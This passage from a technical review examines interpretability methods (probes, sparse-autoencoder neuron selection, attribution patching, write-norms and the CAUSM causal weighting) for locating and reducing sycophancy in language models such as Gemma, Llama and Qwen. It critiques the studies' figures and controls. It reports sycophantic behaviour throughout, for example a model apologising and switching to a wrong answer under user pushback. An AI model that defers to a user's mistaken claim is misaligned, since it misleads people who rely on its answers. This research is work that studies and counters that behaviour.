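The paper doesn't say at which token it recorded the activations, which affects how to interpret a probe accuracy of 99.6%. In its example of a sycophantic conversation, the second reply praises the user for questioning the model and then apologises. The non-sycophantic reply opens with "I understand your doubt, but actually". If the activations came from the reply, a probe could score very well by recognising an apology. High accuracy in the early layers would fit this explanation, since recognising particular words takes little processing.

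Aamir and Bin Adil recorded activations just before the reply began, when no apology could yet reveal the outcome, and found almost no usable signal. Their models were smaller, so this result isn't conclusive. A classifier that uses only the text is a useful control. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning. Its probes on two Qwen models generally did about as well as a text classifier, but beat it by 5.1 and 3.1 points when the test included only the strongest cases of sycophancy.

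Even if the probes learned partly from apologies, steering the heads' outputs along the resulting directions seems to have sometimes affected the answer itself. Asked whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, the unsteered Gemma apologised and switched to the wrong answer. The steered model also apologised, but repeated that *T. rex* and humans were closer.

Genadi and colleagues also measured the attention patterns of the 32 heads with the highest probe accuracy in Gemma and the 32 with the lowest as the model wrote its apology and second answer. The highest-ranked heads concentrated on the user's disagreement and the model's apology, while the lowest-ranked heads spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. The paper suggests that steering works by reducing attention to the user's doubt.

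That explanation goes further than the evidence. Steering changes a head's output after the head has gathered information from earlier tokens, so it doesn't directly change where that head attends. The attention pattern could also result from how the heads were chosen, because a head that attends to an apology is likely to carry information that distinguishes apologetic conversations from others. Steering the 32 lowest-ranked heads would have been more informative, but the study used them only to compare attention. Sixing Chen et al. (2026) are similarly cautious about this line of work, crediting it with showing that reversals can be decoded and reduced but not with establishing the full mechanism.

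Ranking heads for truthfulness would not have worked for reducing sycophancy. Only about a third of the 32 best heads for detecting sycophancy were also among the 32 best for detecting truth. Steering Gemma along the truthfulness directions made both its first and second answers more accurate but did not change its sycophancy rate.

### From sparse features to 3% of the neurons

O'Brien and colleagues used probes to choose what to *train*, which brings their work closer to the question of where to tune. They started from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuild the original vector from that list. The hope is that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. Their method has four steps:

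1. They ran prompts and replies through Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, converted the vectors entering the MLPs into sparse features, and recorded each feature's highest and average value over the text.
2. They trained one linear probe on the features of several layers together, to separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples.
3. They used the autoencoder's decoder to turn the probe's weights back into scores for the coordinates of the original vector.
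4. They ranked the coordinates of all the chosen layers in a single list and kept the highest-scoring ones.

The third step works because the decoder assigns every feature a direction in the original space. If $w_k$ is the probe's weight on feature *k* and $D_{ki}$ is the amount of coordinate *i* in that feature's direction, the coordinate's score is

$$s_i=\sum_k w_k D_{ki}$$

A coordinate gets a large positive or negative score if it contributes to features that strongly predict the label. The cut-off kept the coordinates that together made up 20% of the total absolute score, or 3.2% of the "neurons" in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model. A gradient mask limited training to the MLP weights that read from or write to the selected coordinates. The loss penalised predictions that differed too much from the original model's.

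The training questions came from three public datasets. For each question, Google's Gemini wrote one reply to a neutral prompt and one to a prompt containing a false belief. In one example, the user says that a panel of experts has identified the German group Die Brücke, who were Expressionists, as Impressionists, and the sycophantic reply agrees. The probe therefore seems to have learned from Gemma's activations on text written by another model, and from prompts that differed as well as replies. Such a probe may recognise a deferential exchange without identifying what makes Gemma defer.

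O'Brien and colleagues tuned the models on reworded versions of the misleading prompts combined with the non-sycophantic replies. They then tested the models on opinion questions about natural language processing (NLP), philosophy (PHIL) and politics (POLI). The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer.

| Method | NLP, 2B | PHIL, 2B | POLI, 2B | NLP, 9B | PHIL, 9B | POLI, 9B |
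|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 91.26% | 90.35% | 50.22% | 98.59% | 98.71% | 74.20% |
| Synthetic data | 49.25% | 79.65% | 49.14% | 98.60% | 98.73% | 74.59% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 89.81% | 90.41% | 50.12% | 98.69% | 99.34% | 73.95% |
| Neurons from sparse features | 50.00% | 50.15% | 79.60% | 83.36% | 60.81% | 86.13% |
| Neurons from a plain probe | 50.32% | 53.98% | 86.41% | 79.88% | 69.56% | 92.18% |

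Tuning the selected neurons greatly reduced agreement on two of the three tests in the 2B model and reduced it less in the 9B model. Agreement rose in both models on the political questions (POLI), although the paper's summary lists POLI among the tests on which preference for sycophantic answers decreased. The summary also reports a decrease on a separate set of 53 open-ended questions, but the rate of choosing sycophantic answers there stayed at 37.04% in the 2B model and rose from 33.33% to 44.44% in the 9B model.

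The scores close to 50% are also hard to interpret. With two options, a model that ignored the user's opinion could score 50%, but so could one that picked at random or always chose the same letter. The rise on POLI suggests that the 2B model was not guessing everywhere, but a check on questions with known answers would have helped distinguish a more independent model from a damaged one.

### Did the choice of neurons matter?

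The last two rows of the table differ only in how O'Brien and colleagues chose the neurons. The "plain probe" was trained on the same layers' raw activations, without an autoencoder, and the neurons it selected did about as well overall. The sparse features gave lower scores on five of the six comparisons, but the plain probe did better on NLP in the 9B model and on several of the paper's other tests with that model. Yet the paper reports that the two probes' highest weights differed strongly.

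If two quite different selections of neurons produce similar results, the selection may not matter much. The results may depend mostly on the training data, the loss function and the number of trained weights, in which case many other sets of neurons would have done as well. Or each probe may have found a different set of good neurons. Training several random sets of the same size would distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports no such control.

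The probe accuracies don't show which probe is the better selector, because the paper reports two incompatible sets of figures. In one passage, the plain probe reaches 100% and the sparse-feature probe 93–100%. In the next paragraph, the plain probe reaches about 60% and the sparse-feature probe about 80%, again on examples of the same kind as the training data, and the limitations section repeats these lower figures. The choice of layers is also unclear. According to the appendix, the search covered the last 30% of the MLP layers, but the final list for the 2B model starts at layer 5 of 26.

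Pinpoint tuning barely changed any of the six scores, but the comparison is not a fair test of neurons against attention heads because the two methods also used different training examples. For pinpoint tuning, O'Brien and colleagues chose 48 heads by path patching and generated the training data with Wei Chen et al.'s pipeline, which was built for conversations in which the user doubts an answer. They trained the neurons in their own method on single prompts that contain a false belief, which are much closer to the opinion tests. Pushback and stated opinions involve largely different heads, so one might expect pushback data to have little effect on opinion questions, even if the 48 heads were well chosen for their original purpose.

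### Readable signals that the model may not use

A probe can detect a signal that later components don't use. Suppose a head copies a number from an earlier component and adds it to the residual stream. The number is +1 if the model is about to give in to the user and −1 if it isn't. If every later component multiplies this number by zero, a probe on the head would be 100% accurate, but changing the number would have no effect on the answer.

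The first number shows the opposite problem. The model might give in only because later components receive that 3. But if every training conversation contains pushback, the number is the same in all of them, so a probe can't use it to predict which ones end in a reversal, and a head that carried only this number would score no better than chance. Patching would find that head, because it compares a conversation that contains pushback with one that doesn't.

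Probe accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of a head's output. If we divide the output by 100 and multiply the probe's weights by 100, the predictions stay the same, but the head contributes only a hundredth as much to the residual stream. A weak but consistent signal can therefore rank above a strong one that varies more.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that models can encode information their task doesn't require. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe could still tell past from present tense in one network's internal vectors with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data.

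Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors the networks started with. In a version trained on the full dataset, accuracy on tense was 83.7% with those vectors and 60.1% with random ones. The networks were far simpler than current language models, but a language model also learns much in pre-training that is irrelevant to whether it will agree with a given user.

A more powerful probe doesn't solve the problem. When Genadi and colleagues replaced their linear probes with small neural networks, more heads reached high accuracy, but steering with the new directions worked less well. The comparison is imperfect, because the final weights of such a network apply to its own internal units and needn't correspond to any direction in the head's output. A flexible classifier can also learn more of the distinction itself, so its accuracy depends less on what the head represents.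 One remedy, which *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) attributes to Hewitt and Liang (2019), is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels as well and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

This correction makes the probe a better measure of what a component encodes, but testing whether the model uses that information requires interventions. Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to their results. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), steering an emotion at the layer where a probe read it best worked no better than using a random direction. Even successful steering leaves some doubt about the original mechanism, because a vector added to a head's output can change the answer when later components respond to that direction, whether or not the head normally uses it to make the model give in.

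## Attribution scores and causal models of user influence

Patching every head in Llama-2-13B takes 1,600 runs per conversation. Probing takes far less compute, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the information in a head's output. Attribution patching is meant to approximate the results of patching with close to the compute of probing, by using gradients to predict the effect of each patch. *CAUSM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks heads by weights learned using an assumed causal graph of how a user's opinion relates to the answer.

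### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Suppose a head's output is the vector $a$ when the user objects and $a'$ when the user agrees. Let $M$ be the number that activation patching tracks, such as the difference between two logits. If the swap from $a$ to $a'$ is small, $M$ changes almost in a straight line, so

$$M(a')-M(a)\;\approx\;(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

The gradient on the right is the change in $M$ per unit change in each coordinate of the head's output. If the swap changes two coordinates by −2 and +1, and their gradients are 0.5 and 0.2, the estimated change in $M$ is −1.0 + 0.2 = −0.8.

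One forward pass on each prompt gives $a$ and $a'$ for every head, and one backward pass from $M$ gives every gradient, so three passes score all 1,600 heads. This method saves more computation on smaller components, because there are more of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, each of which would need its own patched run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same three passes to score the connections between components. On average across their tasks, this recovered circuits better than the existing methods, which relied on actual patching.

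The gradient passes through the entire later network, so the score approximates the patching in Sixing Chen et al. (2026), which lets the outputs of later heads change. Approximating the path patching in Wei Chen et al. (2024) would require blocking the gradient wherever it passes through another head.

A logit difference is again a safer choice for $M$ than a probability. If the model is already almost certain to apologise, the gradient of the apology's probability is close to zero for every head.

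### When the straight line fails

Suppose an attention head divides its attention between the user's opinion and the original question. The weight on the opinion is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the opinion's attention score minus the question's, and the logit difference in favour of the user's answer is 4 times that weight. In the original run $s = 8$, so the weight is 0.9997. Patching the head's query lowers $s$ to 0 and the weight to 0.5, which changes the logit difference by −2.00.

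At $s$ = 8, however, the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.00034. The linear estimate is 4 × 0.00034 × (−8) = −0.011, less than a hundredth of the true effect. If we start from the second run, the estimate is too large instead. The slope at $s$ = 0 is 0.25, so the estimate for raising $s$ to 8 is 4 × 0.25 × 8 = +8, while the true change is +2.

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, fixes this case by computing the new attention weight exactly and using a gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less than two forward passes of computation in total. In the example, AtP\* would give the correct −2.00.

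AtP\* also reduces errors that arise when a head's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A head might raise the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of +0.1. If the linear method overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, it estimates the total as 0.01 and the head drops far down the ranking. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A head whose effects cancel in one estimate will usually have a larger value in others. But absolute values hide whether a head pushes towards agreement or away from it, so anyone selecting heads to tune should also keep the signed estimate.

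In tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found that plain attribution patching beat the other approximations they tried, and that the fixes recovered many important components it had missed. Most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the attention weights. They recommend patching the top-ranked components exactly afterwards, which exposes overestimates. Because this doesn't catch important components that were ranked too low to be checked, they also patch random subsets of the remaining components to bound what the ranking may have missed.

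A different remedy averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the score as

$$(a'-a)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial M\!\left(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)}{\partial a}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts and $m$ is the number of points. Some of these points will usually lie where the curve is steep. *EAP-GP* (2025) points out that a straight line between the prompts can still spend much of its length in flat regions, and it adjusts the path to avoid them. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, these methods need a counterpart prompt that lines up with the original. That is awkward for stated opinions, because a prompt with no opinion in it is shorter than one with an opinion.

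### Errors further down the network

Recomputing one attention weight helps when we patch a query or a key, but most rankings for sycophancy patch a head's whole output. The flat regions that matter then lie in later heads and MLPs, and Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error arises there. They found that the curvature of the output with respect to a component was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that local fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete, although they did not run AtP\* in their comparison.

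Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta=a'-a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, the estimate becomes

$$\delta\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

The size of the second term divided by the size of the first gives a reliability score, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the attention example the score is about 4, which correctly marks the estimate as untrustworthy. The correction itself barely helps there, because a curve that is flat enough has a tiny second derivative too. Splitting the swap into five smaller steps and correcting each one works much better:

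| Method | Estimated change in the attention example |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.01 |
| With second-order term, one step | −0.05 |
| With second-order term, five steps | −1.90 |
| Exact patching | −2.00 |

On real models the gains depend heavily on the task. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For Llama-3.1-8B on the sentence-completion task with names, the error fell from 19.8% to 8.4% with one step and to 3.5% with five. On factual recall it fell only from 53.2% to 48.7% with five steps. Stated-opinion tests also ask about facts, so the gains may be small there too, although the paired prompts in this study differed by a random token rather than an opinion.

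One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Someone tuning only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have left it out. The corrected estimate ranked it 12th.

Opinion heads could be especially prone to this problem if, as Sixing Chen et al. believe, they act through later heads. If a later head attends almost entirely to the option the user named, the gradient may make an important opinion head look negligible, though nobody seems to have tested this.

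For attention heads, the simplest solution is probably to patch the doubtful cases exactly. By Zhang and Wang's count, their one-step correction takes two backward passes per head, whereas patching a head takes one forward pass. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a few components exactly and uses the errors found to adjust the other estimates. Over many prompts of one task, the method learns each component's recurring error. That suits a ranking averaged over hundreds of conversations, but the paper lists open-ended language behaviour as not yet evaluated.

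### How much a head writes

A still simpler score uses no gradient. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranks heads by the *write-norm*, the size of the difference between what a head adds to the residual stream in two conditions:

$$w_h=\left\lVert\left(\bar u_h^{+}-\bar u_h^{-}\right)W_O\right\rVert$$

Here $\bar u_h^{+}$ and $\bar u_h^{-}$ are the head's internal vectors at the last token, before its output matrix $W_O$ is applied, averaged over the prompts in each condition. In one condition the user asks the model to confirm a wrong answer to a trivia question, and in the other the user asks it to confirm a correct answer.

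The write-norm is a length, so it has no sign. If one head's output changes by (3, 4) between the conditions and another's by (−3, −4), both have a write-norm of 5 even though the changes are opposite. So we can't tell from a high score whether a head makes the model agree or resist. Pandey found that zeroing a set of high-scoring heads in Gemma-2-2B made the model much more sycophantic.

The score also doesn't measure whether later components respond to the difference. Pandey calls it a form of direct logit attribution, which measures how far a head's output raises or lowers particular logits, but taking the length discards that information. The two conditions differ in whether the user is right, not in whether the model agrees, so a head that detects errors will score highly whatever the model then does. In Gemma-3-27B, the write-norms in the first layer were about 100 times those in other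 layers and dominated the ranking, which Pandey treats as an artefact of the architecture.

### Scores on activations and scores on weights

Attribution patching and write-norms both ask what would happen if a head's *output* changed. Fine-tuning changes weights. A score for choosing what to tune could instead use the gradient of the training loss with respect to each component's weights, since in ordinary gradient descent each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. With learning rate $\eta$, one small step that trains only component $h$ lowers the loss by about

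$$\eta\,\lVert\nabla_{W_h}L\rVert^2$$

The gradient for a head's output matrix $W_O$ can be computed from the gradient for the head's output. Let $u$ be the head's internal vector at one token, so that its output is $uW_O$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for $W_O$ is then the outer product $u^{\top}g$, whose size is $\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert$. The difference δ between two conditions doesn't appear in this gradient.

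The table compares three invented heads from different layers, each with an internal vector of length 1. For simplicity, the training loss is also the attribution metric.

| Head | Difference in output δ | Gradient $g$ | Write-norm | Attribution score | Weight-gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

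Each score ranks a different head first. Head A's output changes a lot, but in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. Swapping head B's output would change the loss most. Head C has the same output in both conditions, so patching it would have no effect, but training its output matrix would reduce the loss fastest.

A weight gradient also depends on the whole training set. Wei Chen et al. trained on some conversations in which the model should stand by its answer and others in which it should apologise. A head that could only make apologies more or less likely would receive opposing gradients from the two groups, which would partly cancel, while a head that could help to tell the two situations apart would keep a larger total gradient. Patching on pushback prompts alone would not reveal this difference between the heads.

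Weight matrices differ in norm, so one may prefer to divide the gradient's norm by that of the weights, $\lVert\nabla_{W_h}L\rVert/\lVert W_h\rVert$. A gradient of norm 0.1 implies a much larger relative change for a matrix of norm 1 than for one of norm 100. Research on "surgical fine-tuning" of image classifiers, which predates the work on sycophancy, found that tuning a few layers could match or beat tuning all of them. The best layers to tune depended on how the new data differed from the old, with early layers working best for blurred or noisy images. An automatic version set each layer's learning rate by this relative gradient.

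Weight gradients also have weaknesses. They describe the start of training, and the ranking may change after a few hundred steps. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales every weight's step, so at first a weight with a tiny gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient. Heads in the same layer add to the same residual stream, so they share the same $g$ at each token. For a single token, the gradients of their output matrices differ in size only through $\lVert u\rVert$, so the score may be better for choosing layers than heads. A large gradient on sycophancy examples also doesn't show whether tuning would damage other abilities, and checking that would require a second gradient on ordinary text. None of the sycophancy studies described so far selected components this way, so it is not known whether it would work better than patching.

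### A causal graph of the user's opinion

Li, Tang and colleagues start from a theory of sycophancy. They divide the prompt into the user's preference, $X_P$, and the part that calls on general knowledge, $X_G$. They divide the model's internal representations into a causal part, $Z_C$, and a spurious part, $Z_S$. The target answer is $Y$.

In the causal graph, $Z_C$ causes $Y$, and this relationship stays the same across datasets. $Z_S$ is only correlated with $Y$, either because $Y$ influences $Z_S$, a hidden common cause affects both, or biased data selection links them. The spurious path runs from the user's preference through $Z_S$ to the answer. For instance, if a model has learned from examples in which users were usually right, the user's view will predict the answer without making it correct.

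The paper proves that, if the graph is right, the user's preference carries no further information about $Y$ once $Z_C$ is known:

$$I(X_P;Y\mid Z_C)=0$$

$I$ is conditional mutual information, which is zero only when the two variables are independent given the third. The same equation fails for any representation that retains all the information in $Z_S$. This suggests finding $Z_C$ by looking for a representation that predicts the answer well and makes the user's preference irrelevant.

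The graph makes most sense if $Y$ is the *correct* answer, although the paper sometimes describes it as the model's output. In a forward pass, the activations produce the output, so the output can't influence them. And if the spurious part had no causal effect on the output, removing it would not reduce sycophancy.

### Learning a weight for each head

To apply the idea, Li, Tang and colleagues freeze the model and multiply each head's output by a learned weight. Exact mutual information is impractical to compute, so they replace it with the gap between two losses:

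$$\min_{W}\max_{\bar X_P}\;L(X_P)+\gamma\,\bigl|L(X_P)-L(\bar X_P)\bigr|$$

$L(X_P)$ is the usual prediction loss with the user's preference in the prompt, $L(\bar X_P)$ is the loss after replacing the preference with other text, and γ sets how much the gap between the two losses adds to the total. Training alternates between finding the replacement that makes the gap largest and adjusting the head weights $W$ to reduce the total. With γ = 1, losses of 2.0 and 1.2 give a total of 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8. If new weights changed the losses to 1.6 and 1.5, the total would fall to 1.6 + 0.1 = 1.7.

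Equal losses are a weaker condition than independence, because a model could get different questions wrong with and without the opinion and still have the same average loss.

After training, the paper ranks the heads by weight and treats those with the *largest* weights as most closely tied to sycophancy. This is surprising because the weighted outputs are supposed to form the causal part, so one would expect sycophantic heads to have weights near zero. The paper doesn't derive this reversal from the theory, but it tests the ranking by removing heads in groups of eight and measuring how much each removal reduces the effect of the user's preference on the log-probability of a sycophantic answer.

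Removing the highest-ranked groups of heads reduced the effect by roughly 0.06 to 0.07 on the paper's plots. Removing the lowest-ranked groups reduced it by roughly 0.03 to 0.045, which the paper describes as minimal. The ranking seems to contain information, but removing the lowest-ranked groups still produced about half the reduction of removing the highest-ranked ones.

The simpler version of CAUSM removes the top 10 heads. The full version shifts the outputs of the top 48. For each head, it computes the difference $d$ between the output with the original prompt and the output with the replacement text, and subtracts a fraction of it:

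$$\text{output}-\lambda\,|w|\,d$$

Here $w$ is the head's learned weight, and λ, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the edit. If $d$ came from the same prompt and λ|$w$| were 1, the edit would be an activation patch, producing exactly the output under the replacement text. If λ|$w$| is smaller or $d$ comes from other prompts, the edit works like a steering vector.

### Results and missing controls

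The main test used Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA questions with four kinds of hint, in which the user tentatively endorsed or rejected a correct or incorrect answer. The last column shows how much each method changed the model's general next-token predictions, measured by KL divergence.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on worst hint | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.15% | 23.21% | 0.00 |
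| Full fine-tuning | 42.82% | 22.71% | 0.01 |
| Remove heads chosen by probe | 44.73% | 23.80% | 0.30 |
| Remove heads chosen by path patching | 45.71% | 25.38% | 0.23 |
| Remove heads chosen by CAUSM | 47.15% | 30.95% | 0.24 |
| Shift heads chosen by CAUSM | 48.09% | 32.54% | 0.56 |

CAUSM's advantage over path patching is small on average and larger on the worst hint. Shifting the heads along a direction from an earlier steering method gave 47.81%, so the choice of direction accounts for little of the average gain. Both versions of CAUSM also changed the model's general predictions far more than full fine-tuning did, so intervening on a few heads does not necessarily change them less than training every weight. The fine-tuning included ordinary web text, which probably helped keep its effect on general predictions small.

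Under pushback on MMLU, removing CAUSM's heads raised accuracy from 29.55% to 53.94%. Removing heads chosen by probe raised it to 49.27%, and removing heads chosen by path patching raised it to 47.44%. Because the other two rankings produced most of the same gain, a control that removes 10 random heads would be useful, but the paper does not include one. In Qwen-7B-Chat, removing CAUSM's heads lowered the corresponding score from 58.50% to 56.00%, although it raised accuracy on most of the other tests.

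The method's other settings also matter. Accuracy declined once more than about 32 heads were removed. Initializing the replacement text with an instruction to be objective worked better than using a subjective or random one. Relearning the head weights on pushback data raised MMLU accuracy further, from 53.94% to 57.33%, as expected if pushback relies on different heads.

### Which heads to train

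This method combines an assumed causal model with experimental interventions. The graph, the division into $Z_C$ and $Z_S$, and the stability of $Z_C$ across datasets are assumptions, and the proof only derives consequences from them. In the experiments, replacing the preference text shows how the user's words affect the loss, and removing or shifting heads shows that those heads affect the answers. Neither intervention confirms that a selected head carries a "spurious" representation in the sense of the graph.

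The learned weights don't measure individual effects either. Li, Tang and colleagues criticise probing and path patching for treating components as independent. Learning all the weights together addresses that, but ranking heads by their individual weights loses part of the advantage. If two heads always write the same vector, weights of 1 and 0 produce the same total as 0 and 1 or 0.5 and 0.5, so which head ranks higher may be arbitrary.

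Multiplying a head's output by 0.5 has the same effect as halving its output matrix, so training the output matrices can achieve any result that reweighting can. Training can also change the direction of a head's output, so a head may be worth retraining even if reweighting it doesn't help.

Li, Tang and colleagues did not fine-tune the heads they selected. The closest evidence comes from Yin and colleagues' LoFiT, in which briefly trained scaling factors were successful. LoFiT left the heads' weights unchanged, however, and did not test sycophancy.

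## Whether the rankings agree and survive ablation

Path patching, activation patching, probes, write-norms and learned head weights each rank attention heads. If the rankings mostly agreed, someone tuning a model could use whichever method needs the least computation. Nobody seems to have compared all five on one model with the same prompts, but Pandey compares rankings for several tasks across twelve models and checks write-norms against patching in three of those models. Ablation is a second test, because removing heads that make a model agree with the user should make it agree less.

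### How many heads two lists share by chance

If two methods each picked *K* of a model's *N* heads at random, their lists would share $K^2/N$ heads on average. For two lists of 64 from the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B, the average is 64 × 64 / 1,600 = 2.56. Two random lists would share eight or more heads less than once in 200 tries, so an overlap of eight would be convincing statistical evidence that the methods agree more than chance predicts. But someone who switched from one list to the other would still be tuning 56 different heads.

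Chance overlap is higher when both methods favour the same layers. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers of 40 heads. If both lists came from the same ten layers, which hold 400 heads, two random picks of 64 would share 64 × 64 / 400 = 10.24 heads on average. A fairer baseline is the overlap that remains after shuffling the heads within each layer.

Pandey sets *K* to the square root of *N*, rounded up, which keeps the overlap expected by chance at about one head. For the same share of matching heads, the ratio of observed to chance overlap is therefore higher in larger models. If the two lists were identical, the ratio would be about 14 in a model with 208 heads and 71 in one with 5,120. The share of the list that matches is easier to compare across models.

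### Heads for sycophancy and heads for falsehood

Pandey tests twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For sycophancy, the write-norm again compares wrong trivia answers from the user with right ones. In a second task, the model judges whether a statement is true, and the write-norm compares false statements with true ones. Pandey calls this "factual lying", meaning only that a signal inside the model separates true from false statements. The two tasks used different questions, so a head could not rank highly on both by responding to the same names.

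Across models, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same for both tasks, with a median of 67%. Gemma-2-2B had the largest share (13 of 15) and Phi-4 the smallest (16 of 40). In the eight models where Pandey shuffled heads within layers, the overlap stayed far above chance.

The shared heads seem to respond to whether a claim is correct. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with another task that involved correctness, 13 of the 15 heads still matched, compared with 5 when the new task didn't involve correctness. Only one match would be expected by chance, so some heads probably rank highly for almost any contrast.

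These results show agreement between two tasks under one method, but not that two methods would pick the same heads for sycophancy. Both tasks also contrast wrong claims with right ones, so heads that only detect errors would produce the same overlap. Sixing Chen et al. (2026) raise this objection, arguing that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. The user states an opinion in both of Pandey's conditions, so a head that only marks which option the user named might produce similar output in both and get a low score.

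The heads' positions fit that reading. The opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B lie in the first 17 of 32 layers, while Pandey's 48 shared heads in Qwen2.5-72B lie in the last 30 of 80. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Pandey also ranked heads on contested claims with no correct answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". In all five models tested, some of the same heads ranked highest, but the direction for these opinions was nearly perpendicular to the direction for correctness (cosine below 0.14). The same head can therefore rank highly for two tasks while contributing something different to each.

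### Write-norms against patching

In three models of up to 8 billion parameters, Pandey patched each head separately and compared the effects with the write-norms. The correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. Pandey treats this as validating the write-norm, but correlations of this size account for only about 17% to 37% of the variation in patching effects. Pandey doesn't report how many heads appear at the top of both lists, which would matter most to someone choosing heads to tune.

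Patching also gave less support for a shared set of heads in the largest of the three models. The top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for falsehood had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is still about 13.7 times the chance overlap of 15 × 15 / 1,024 = 0.22 (the paper reports 2.8 times, which doesn't match its formula). But when heads were ranked by write-norm, the same model's lists shared 21 of 32 heads, so some of the agreement between tasks may come from how the heads are scored.

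Pandey notes that Genadi and colleagues reported only limited overlap between the directions for sycophancy and truth, and attributes the discrepancy to differences in prompt format. That may be right, but Genadi and colleagues also used probes and tested pushback, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the discrepancy.

### Heads that resist the user

When Pandey set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the rate of sycophantic answers rose from 28% to 81%. Accuracy on factual judgements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. In other models, however, removing heads ranked by patching reduced agreement with stated opinions in Sixing Chen et al.'s experiments and reduced apologies in Wei Chen et al.'s (2024).

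This is probably because many of Pandey's heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, which helps the model disagree. The write-norm has no sign, so it ranks such a head as highly as one that pushes equally hard towards agreement. The direction also varies between models. The table shows how much the logit difference in favour of agreeing changed after Pandey zeroed each set of heads.

| Model | Shared heads | Random heads, matched | Random heads, unmatched |
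|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

Zeroing the shared heads made five of the six models more likely to agree with a mistaken user. Qwen3-8B's sycophancy rate instead fell by 61 points, from 100% to 39%. Its factual accuracy stayed at 50%, but guessing would give the same score on a balanced true-or-false test, so we can't tell whether the ablation damaged the model.

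Pandey describes the random heads in the control as matched on write-norm, but they are matched on the size of the output matrix $W_O$. Matching on write-norm would be difficult because the shared heads were chosen for having the highest write-norms. The control tests whether removing any heads with large output matrices would have the same effect as removing the shared heads. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B it clearly would not. In Mistral-7B, removing the matched random heads produced about two thirds of the shift that removing the shared heads did, so there is much less reason to think the shared heads are special.

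Using write-norms to choose which heads to remove or scale down could easily make a model more sycophantic. Patching each candidate and keeping the sign of its effect would avoid this. The sign matters less for fine-tuning, since training can strengthen heads that reduce sycophancy as well as weaken those that increase it. Heads that detect errors might even be good ones to train, but no one appears to have tried this.

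Whether a head promotes or restrains agreement can also depend on the rest of the network. In another experiment, Pandey switched off every attention head in Gemma-2-2B and then restored the top-ranked shared heads. With two heads restored, the model agreed with 58% of the wrong claims, compared with 32% for the intact model on the same test. So heads from a set that restrained agreement in the full model appeared to promote it when the other heads were off. But a model with only two working attention heads can barely process the question, so its agreement may have little to do with sycophancy.

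### Training that leaves the signal in place

Pandey also trained two models against sycophancy, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred of two replies more likely relative to the other. The 1,000 training pairs came from trivia questions. The preferred reply disagreed with the user in the half where the user was wrong, and agreed in the rest, where the user was right, so that the models would not learn to disagree with everything. A sham version of the training used the same prompts but chose the preferred reply at random.

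Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B, a relative drop of 93%, and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, a relative drop of 46%. The test had only 50 held-out questions, so the number of sycophantic answers probably fell from 14 to 1 in Mistral and from 26 to 14 in Gemma.

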